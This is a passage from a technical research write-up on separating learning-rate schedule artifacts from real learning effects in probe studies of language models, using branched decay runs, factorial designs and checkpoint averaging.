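| Name-and-task probes, OLMo-3 7B in reinforcement learning | Start of the run | 0.150 frozen, 0.072 refitted | Not stated | 1 | Undecidable |
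| Reasoning, RoBERTa | No stable peak | Not established | Not established | Not established | Undecidable |

Of the curves unlikely to be schedule artifacts, Wilam's OpenCoder margin is the firmest case, because the learning rate there is documented as constant. The long decline in OLMo-2 1B is also unlikely to be an artifact. Warmup may have helped set the position of its peak, but checking this requires comparing the measurements with the 1B model's own training settings.

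The clearest fall in accuracy is still in the early layers of EffVit, the image classifier whose later layers kept improving, but neither of the plausible schedule artifacts is a fall in accuracy. To explain the EffVit result, a single schedule would have to harm the early layers while helping, or at least not harming, the later ones. That is possible, since layers can respond differently to the same learning rate, but a curve from one schedule can't show that it happened.

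## How can a matched experiment separate schedule from learning?

A researcher can separate the effect of the schedule from that of further training by copying a network at several points in its run and training the copies on the same data at different learning rates. Developers already branch runs this way to save computing time, so controlling for schedule artifacts mostly requires adding probes.

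### A trunk with four branches

With branches leaving a constant-rate trunk at 10, 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens, the procedure is:

1. Train the trunk to 88 billion tokens and save its complete state at each branch point.
2. Start a branch from each saved state and lower its learning rate to zero, over a further 10% of the tokens read so far.
3. Give the branch the same batches, in the same order, that the trunk reads next.
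4. Where the branch ends, fit the same kind of probe to the branch and to the trunk.

The costs, in billions of tokens, are:

| Branch leaves at | Extra training for the branch | Probe branch and trunk at | Cost of a separate run to that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 40 | 4 | 44 | 44 |
| 80 | 8 | 88 | 88 |
| Total | 15 | | 165 |

The two networks in each pair are identical up to the branch point and train on the same text afterwards. They differ only in the learning rate and its effects, such as weaker weight decay. This makes them more closely matched than the networks in EvoLM, which compared separate runs.

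The trunk and branches together use 103 billion tokens. Four separate runs would use 165 billion and produce only the decayed networks, without their constant-rate twins. In the usual WSD procedure, as Wen and colleagues describe it, the trunk stops where the last branch begins. Here it continues for another 8 billion tokens to produce the last twin. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the whole design needs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations for a 1-billion-parameter model. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish in about 430 hours.

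A checkpoint must include the optimizer state as well as the weights. Optimizers like AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, and a branch that starts without them takes different steps from the trunk for reasons unrelated to the schedule. *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026), an astronomy paper, forks its runs from snapshots of the whole training state. For the decay to take up a fraction c of the finished run, a fork from epoch k must end at epoch k/(1 − c). By that rule, a 10% decay from 10 billion tokens would end at 11.1 billion. The decays in the table are slightly shorter, at 9.1% of the finished run.

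Several groups have trained networks in this pattern for other purposes. Hägele and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter model for 200,000 steps and ran a cooldown every 20,000 steps. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes branches from an 8-billion-parameter trunk that ended at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Benchmark scores rose rapidly after each decay began. Neither group fitted property probes to the branches.

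A branch and the trunk can train on the same number of tokens without moving equally far along the river. The learning rates in a linear decay to zero add up to half the total for the same number of steps on the trunk. Measured by summed learning rate, the last branch has therefore moved only as far as the trunk had at 84 billion tokens, or about 82.7 billion with a one-minus-square-root decay. Also probing the trunk at that point requires no extra training, and it shows whether the branch differs from its twin merely because it is slightly behind.

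### How long each decay should last

The branches in the table have proportional decays, so the last decay is eight times as long as the first. If decay gradually damages a property, the last branch could show more damage just because its decay lasted longer, which would look like forgetting over the course of training.

A fixed decay length avoids this, but it becomes a smaller share of the run as training gets longer. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues decayed each dense-model branch in the first phase for 100,000 steps, which was 10% of the shortest finished run and 3.3% of the longest. In their trials with a smaller token budget, longer decays gave better results over the whole range they tested. A fixed decay might therefore leave more noise in the later networks, especially if old noise takes longer to fade.

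The exact length of the decay may not matter much for the loss. Wen and colleagues found almost the same final loss with decays of 8% to 12% of the run. In a long run by Hägele and colleagues, 10,000 cooldown steps out of 200,000 nearly matched a cosine schedule, which suggests that a short decay can be enough if it contains enough steps. But Belloni and colleagues' image network needed a decay of 35%. Nobody has measured how long a probe's accuracy takes to settle.

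A researcher can test whether decay length explains the difference in decodability by adding a short decay late in training and a long one early. A 1-billion-token decay from the 80-billion-token point and an 8-billion-token decay from the 10-billion-token point would add 9 billion tokens of training, and the trunk already provides a matched checkpoint for each. If decodability is lower after the late decay than after the early one at both lengths, the difference in length isn't the cause.

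The final learning rate should also be the same for every branch. Hägele and colleagues lowered the loss of a cosine run by decaying the rate to zero instead of 10% of its peak, but in a 1-billion-parameter model this reduced the average benchmark score from 46.26 to 45.88. The last part of the decay could also affect probe accuracy differently from loss.

Branches also shouldn't start just after a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss that can take many steps to subside. In a 100-million-parameter model, Wen and colleagues saw a validation loss about 0.02 higher when the decay began right after a spike. For this reason, they started one branch of another model earlier, at 22 billion tokens instead of 22.5 billion. Researchers should set a rule for moving branches before looking at any probe results.

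### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an earlier study found that a property became less decodable late in training. The table gives invented accuracies that would fit each explanation:

| Explanation | Trunk at 22 billion | Trunk at 88 billion | Branch at 22 billion | Branch at 88 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing noise masks the property | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Training removes the property | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
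| Decay damages the property | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If noise masks the property, accuracy falls on the trunk but not among the decayed endpoints, because decay removes the noise. If further training removes the property, accuracy falls in both. If decay is the cause, each branch ends with lower accuracy than its matching trunk checkpoint, whether the branch starts early or late. In that case, a study that probed the trunk at 22 billion tokens and only the finished model at 88 billion would find a drop from 0.80 to 0.75, which could look like forgetting.

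Real results may not fit any row. For example, decay might lower accuracy by 0.01 at 22 billion tokens and by 0.06 at 88 billion, while accuracy on the trunk stays flat. Longer training would then have increased the accuracy lost to decay without making the property less decodable at the constant rate. The decline with training would be real, but it would appear only among networks that have finished their decay.

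Probing each pair several times during the decay would help identify the mechanism. Masking should decrease as the learning rate falls, with a delay if old noise fades slowly. Damage from another change, such as a move into a sharper region, could follow a different time course.

Another test is to repeat the design at half the trunk's learning rate. Masking should weaken because there is less oscillation. A real loss should remain, though it might come later if it depends on the sum of the learning rates. The repeat would also guard against a trunk rate that suits short runs but not long ones. *Survey of Optimizers* warns that a constant-rate trunk isn't fully independent of run length if the best peak rate depends on the number of tokens. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) fits the best rate separately for 60, 120, 240, 480 and 960 billion tokens, using six learning rates and four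 model sizes.

A decline seen in an earlier cosine run might not appear in the trunk or any of the branches. The original result could still be correct, because a cosine schedule keeps the network at low learning rates for much longer than a short decay does. The researcher should therefore repeat the cosine schedule as well, which takes another 88 billion tokens. If the decline appears only in that run, it is still a schedule effect, but a short decay is not enough to cause it.

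### Changing the data as well as the rate

Many models switch to new data when the decay begins, so the design needs two more runs to explain their probe curves. Starting from the same checkpoint, one copy keeps the old data and the constant rate, another decays on the old data, another keeps the constant rate on the new data, and the last changes both. Suppose the probe accuracies are:

| | Old data | New data |
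|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Decay | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Decay alone changes accuracy by −0.03, and new data alone by −0.01. These add up to −0.04, but changing both gives −0.06. The remaining −0.02 is the interaction, the extra effect of combining them:

0.74 − 0.77 − 0.79 + 0.80 = −0.02

Decay lowers decodability by 0.03 on the old data and 0.05 on the new data, so it would be wrong to report only that decay caused half of the total fall. At the 80-billion-token branch point, the trunk and its branch supply the two runs on old data, so the two runs on new data add only 16 billion tokens.

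The effect of new data likely interacts with the schedule, because a network retains less from data it reads at a very low learning rate, as Bergsma and colleagues showed.

*MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish language model, shows how to separate the effect of context length as well. The context length, the data mix and the share of masked words all changed when the learning rate began to decay. After 5,000 shared steps, the developers split the run into two branches, one that kept the longer context of 8,192 tokens and one that returned to 1,024. Both followed the same learning-rate curve for the remaining 4,810 steps. The rate had already fallen to about 29% of its peak at the split, so the comparison can isolate the effect of context length only over the rest of the decay.

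Each added two-way choice doubles the number of runs in a complete design, so five choices require 32. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues tested five changes to their data with only eight runs, each of which continued training an 8-billion-parameter model for about 210 billion tokens. Their design can't separate the effect of one change from the interaction between two others, but the researchers accepted this because they expected interactions between such different datasets to be small.

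That assumption would be risky for learning rate and data. Suppose a researcher tests rate, data and context length in four runs instead of eight, and uses the long context in the runs where neither or both of the other factors change. If context has no effect, the accuracies are still those in the table above. The long-context runs average 0.77 and the short-context runs 0.78, so the longer context seems to lower accuracy by 0.01, but this difference comes entirely from the interaction between rate and data.

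### Seeds, test examples and probe settings

Effects of 0.01 or 0.02 are hard to measure. With 2,000 test examples, an accuracy of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.009. The interaction combines four accuracies, and if each came from its own 2,000 examples, its standard error would be about 0.019, nearly as large as the larger effect. Reducing it to 0.005 would take about 28,000 examples per network. Testing all four networks on the same examples usually reduces the error, because they tend to misclassify the same ones.

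Running more seeds reduces the uncertainty caused by variation between training runs, which adding test examples can't do. Each seed here is a new trunk with its own branches, not a refitted probe. If the effect of decay varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect is about ±0.025 with three seeds and about ±0.012 with five.

Branches from the same trunk also vary with the order of the data. Repeating the cooldown from one checkpoint, as Dremov and colleagues did, is a way to measure this variation. Each repeat of the control should use a new data order, shared by a decayed copy and a constant-rate copy. An extra pair requires 2 billion tokens at the first branch point and 16 billion at the last.

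Any noisy curve has a highest point, so finding the peak on one seed and testing for the decline on the others is safer. The same caution applies to choosing which properties to test. In *Representational drift in a code model*, a pilot with 30 Python constructs showed a rank correlation of 0.54 between how common a construct was and how well its neurons persisted, but the correlation disappeared in the full set of 162.

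The paper also shows how to check whether a flat curve is evidence that nothing changed. Wilam added artificial settling of neurons to the measured curves at five points in training to see whether the method would detect it. The method detected at least 99% of abrupt cases at every point, but none of the gradual cases centred on 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens. A researcher who finds no decline among decayed endpoints could likewise add an artificial drop of 0.03 to the results and count how often the analysis detects it.

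Test sentences often come from a few templates, which makes them less independent than they look. Wilam's two sets of prompts for each construct used the same eight code patterns, so the difference between them measured only the effect of the surrounding code. To estimate the remaining uncertainty, Wilam resampled whole patterns instead of individual prompts. Probe studies that use templates can likewise resample whole templates instead of individual sentences.

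The researcher should fix the probe's settings before training starts. For example, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses linear probes on the residual stream at each layer of Pythia, trained using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001. For grammatical relations, it keeps only labels with at least 100 training and 10 test tokens. For measures such as word-sequence probabilities, it also fits probes to control targets drawn separately for each distinct sequence. For the schedule control, the researcher should add standardized features and a second penalty strength to catch effects of activation scale.

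Probe accuracy can be high even before training. He et al. probed Pythia-6.9B for the name that should come next in sentences where one person gives something to another, and accuracy was already 0.928 at initialization. Their test of subject-verb agreement used 320 examples, which was enough to detect the large early changes they studied. But at an accuracy of 0.80, the standard error would be 0.022, which is too large to detect the effects in the two-by-two example.

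The researcher should compare frozen-probe scores on each branch with those on its matched counterpart on the trunk, because a probe fitted at the last branch point is tested after eight times as much further training as one fitted at the first.

Finally, the researcher should save the activations for individual examples at every probed checkpoint, or at least the weights needed to recompute them. The OpenCoder recordings lack these activations for the decaying branch.

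### Stretched schedules, restarts and repeated decays

Another approach is to train a separate cosine run for each token count, so that every final checkpoint has completed its schedule. Hägele and colleagues found that the cosine run scheduled to end at a given step always had the lowest perplexity at that step. This approach avoids comparing unfinished checkpoints, but it requires 165 billion training tokens in the example. It also stretches the whole schedule, so longer runs spend more tokens at low learning rates. With a cosine that ends at 10% of the peak, the rate is below half its peak for about 5 billion tokens of the 11-billion-token run and 41 billion of the 88-billion-token run. If long exposure to low rates harms a property, the harm will look like an effect of more training.

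Wen and colleagues suggest that a long time at low learning rates makes a model less suitable for further training. They trained four 600-million-parameter models in two halves of 50 billion tokens each, using either a cosine schedule or a mostly constant rate in each half. Models with the mostly constant rate in the first half ended with a lower loss, whichever schedule followed. Wen and colleagues measured only the loss, but probes on the same four runs could show whether any property also becomes harder to decode.

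Raising the learning rate again after a decay tests whether the change in decodability is reversible. If decay only removed masking, accuracy should soon return to the trunk's level. If decay damaged the property, accuracy would stay low until the network relearned it. A quick recovery would be ambiguous, though, because a high rate also speeds up learning. Hägele and colleagues saw the loss spike and recover slowly when they restarted a finished cosine run. Wen and colleagues did not see comparable lasting harm after WSD's short decays.

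Gotmare and colleagues' results on an image classifier are a reason not to judge a restart's effect from the weights. They interpolated linearly between the weights saved just before the restarts at epochs 70 and 150, and found that the training loss was much higher in the middle than at the ends. The same was true between epochs 30 and 150. A run without restarts showed no such barrier between its checkpoints. Yet the restart had little effect on the activations, so a large change in the weights may leave intact most of the information a refitted probe uses.

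WSD-S resumes from each decayed checkpoint instead of returning to the trunk, so it seems to offer the whole series of decayed networks without extra training. One run of 88 billion tokens could provide endpoints at 11, 22, 44 and 88 billion. Wen and colleagues used endpoints at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens for models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The losses were within 0.006 of those from separate cosine runs, and usually slightly lower than WSD's for the same total computation.

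In WSD-S, the progress made in each decay carries over to the next stage, and so would any damage. If each decay permanently lowered a probe's accuracy by 0.02 and training had no other effect on it, independent branches from a trunk at 0.80 would all score 0.78. The WSD-S endpoints would score 0.78, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.72, which would look like forgetting. WSD-S also has no constant-rate counterpart at each endpoint. It is a good way to produce models for several training budgets, but a poor control for this question. It could be useful alongside the branches, since a difference between the two final networks would show that earlier decays had a lasting effect.

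### Averaging checkpoints instead of decaying

Averaging the weights of several trunk checkpoints can imitate a decay without any extra training. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, work out which decay a given average imitates. Take four checkpoints in a row and call the total updates between them g₁, g₂ and g₃. Their equal average is:

first checkpoint − (¾ g₁ + ½ g₂ + ¼ g₃)

The last checkpoint includes every update at full size, while the average of the checkpoints shrinks later updates more, as a linear decay would. A weighted average multiplies each update by the total weight of the checkpoints after it, so a researcher can choose the weights to imitate a one-minus-square-root decay or any other falling curve.

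The match is only approximate because the formula keeps the updates the same. In a real decay, smaller steps lead the network to different weights, where the gradients differ. Averaging removes oscillation but doesn't let the network enter the sharper regions accessible at a low rate.

In the two-weight valley, averaging ten checkpoints with unrelated displacements divides the hill component by ten, about as much as a tenfold cut in the learning rate would. The average is slightly behind the latest checkpoint along the river, because it sits in the middle of the stretch the checkpoints cover.

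Results in real networks are mixed. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging greatly improved their 210-million-parameter model at a constant rate, but a cooldown still gave a lower loss. The best averaging windows covered 2,500 steps or fewer. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested averaging on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging, with three seeds each. Averages from the middle of a long run performed much like models from shorter runs with a complete decay, and windows of about 1% of the run worked best. But averaging alone at a constant rate gave worse final results than decay did on every task except medical imaging, where scores varied a lot between runs. Averaging added little if the rate had already decayed to zero.

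Tian and colleagues report the opposite ranking in a much larger experiment. They started from a model with 16.3 billion parameters (1.4 billion active per token) that had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They then trained two copies for 400 billion tokens on the same high-quality data, one with decay and one without, and averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate copy. The best averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, and the best decayed model scored 62.67. The length of training the average covered mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes using checkpoint averaging in place of decay for models with up to 1 trillion parameters, with average gains of 1% to 2%.

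The conflict may come partly from what each group measured, since a higher benchmark score doesn't require a lower loss. Tian and colleagues also chose the highest-scoring checkpoint from each method after trying several averaging windows, which could favour averaging slightly. They had only one decayed run, so a different length or shape of decay might have done better.

Averaging checkpoints takes little compute and can test whether oscillation is masking a property from probes. If a refitted probe scores much higher on the averaged checkpoint than on the individual ones, oscillation was masking the property. A low score on the average is less informative, because averaging may not have removed enough noise. Averaging also can't reproduce damage that depends on actually training at a low rate. If the averaged checkpoints show a flat curve but the decayed branches fall below it, the decay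 must have changed something besides reducing oscillation.

On the 88-billion-token trunk, a 1% window would cover about 0.9 billion tokens. Ten checkpoints in such a window at each of the four points would be enough to try this before training any branches.

### What researchers can do with public checkpoints

No published study appears to have run the full control with probes for labelled properties. Several have completed parts of it:

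| Study | Constant and decayed copies at equal tokens | Same data for both | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Yes, from 20 to 25 billion tokens | Yes | Loss |
| Dremov and colleagues | Two decay shapes, no constant-rate copy for the probes | Yes | Next-token probes |
| Tian and colleagues | Yes, over 400 billion tokens | Yes | Benchmarks |
| Rofin and colleagues | Yes, over 2,000 steps | Yes | Sharpness |
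| *Representational drift in a code model* | Trunk and branch | No | Neurons and loss, with probes only on the trunk |

Anyone who still has the checkpoints from Tian and colleagues' two copies could, without further training, compare how constant and decaying learning rates affect probe accuracy, but one pair can't show whether an effect depends on when the decay starts. Checkpoints from the three LLM-jp-4 branches, and from the trunk at the same token counts, would come closest to the full design.

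With OpenCoder, a researcher could already probe the decaying branch, preferably for something harder than Python syntax. The branch ends at 1.67 trillion tokens, and the nearest trunk checkpoints in Wilam's recordings are at about 1.53 and 1.91 trillion. If accuracy is the same at both trunk checkpoints but different at the end of the branch, more training is unlikely to be the cause, though the new data still could be.

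Separating the effect of the learning rate from that of the data requires more training, starting from a public checkpoint. Rofin and colleagues' SmolLM3 experiment did this, training each copy of the model on about 4 billion tokens. A better version would use a longer decay and a model whose training data is public. If the release lacks optimizer states, as OpenCoder's does, both copies should share a stretch of training at the constant rate before they split, so that the optimizer can rebuild its running averages.

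Public cosine runs allow a different test, in which one copy of a model continues the original decay and the other keeps its current learning rate. The late decline in the last layer of the two smallest Pythia models would be a good first case because testing it takes relatively little compute. Running both copies of both models from 150 to 300 billion tokens would take about 290 GPU hours at the speed assumed earlier, or more in practice, because small models use a GPU less efficiently. If the decline appears only in the copies with a falling rate, the schedule is responsible. If it appears in both, continued decay isn't necessary for it.

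*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) offers another candidate for this experiment. It probed OLMo-2 7B between steps 5,000 and 734,000 for the dictionary form of a word, such as "run" for "running". Accuracy was higher at early checkpoints than at later ones, while accuracy for grammatical endings stayed flat. The learning rate was falling over most of that period. Putting a copy of an early checkpoint through a short decay on the original data would show whether the dictionary form becomes harder to read even without the hundreds of thousands of further steps. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints within the early and late parts of the run would be a first check for masking that takes less compute.
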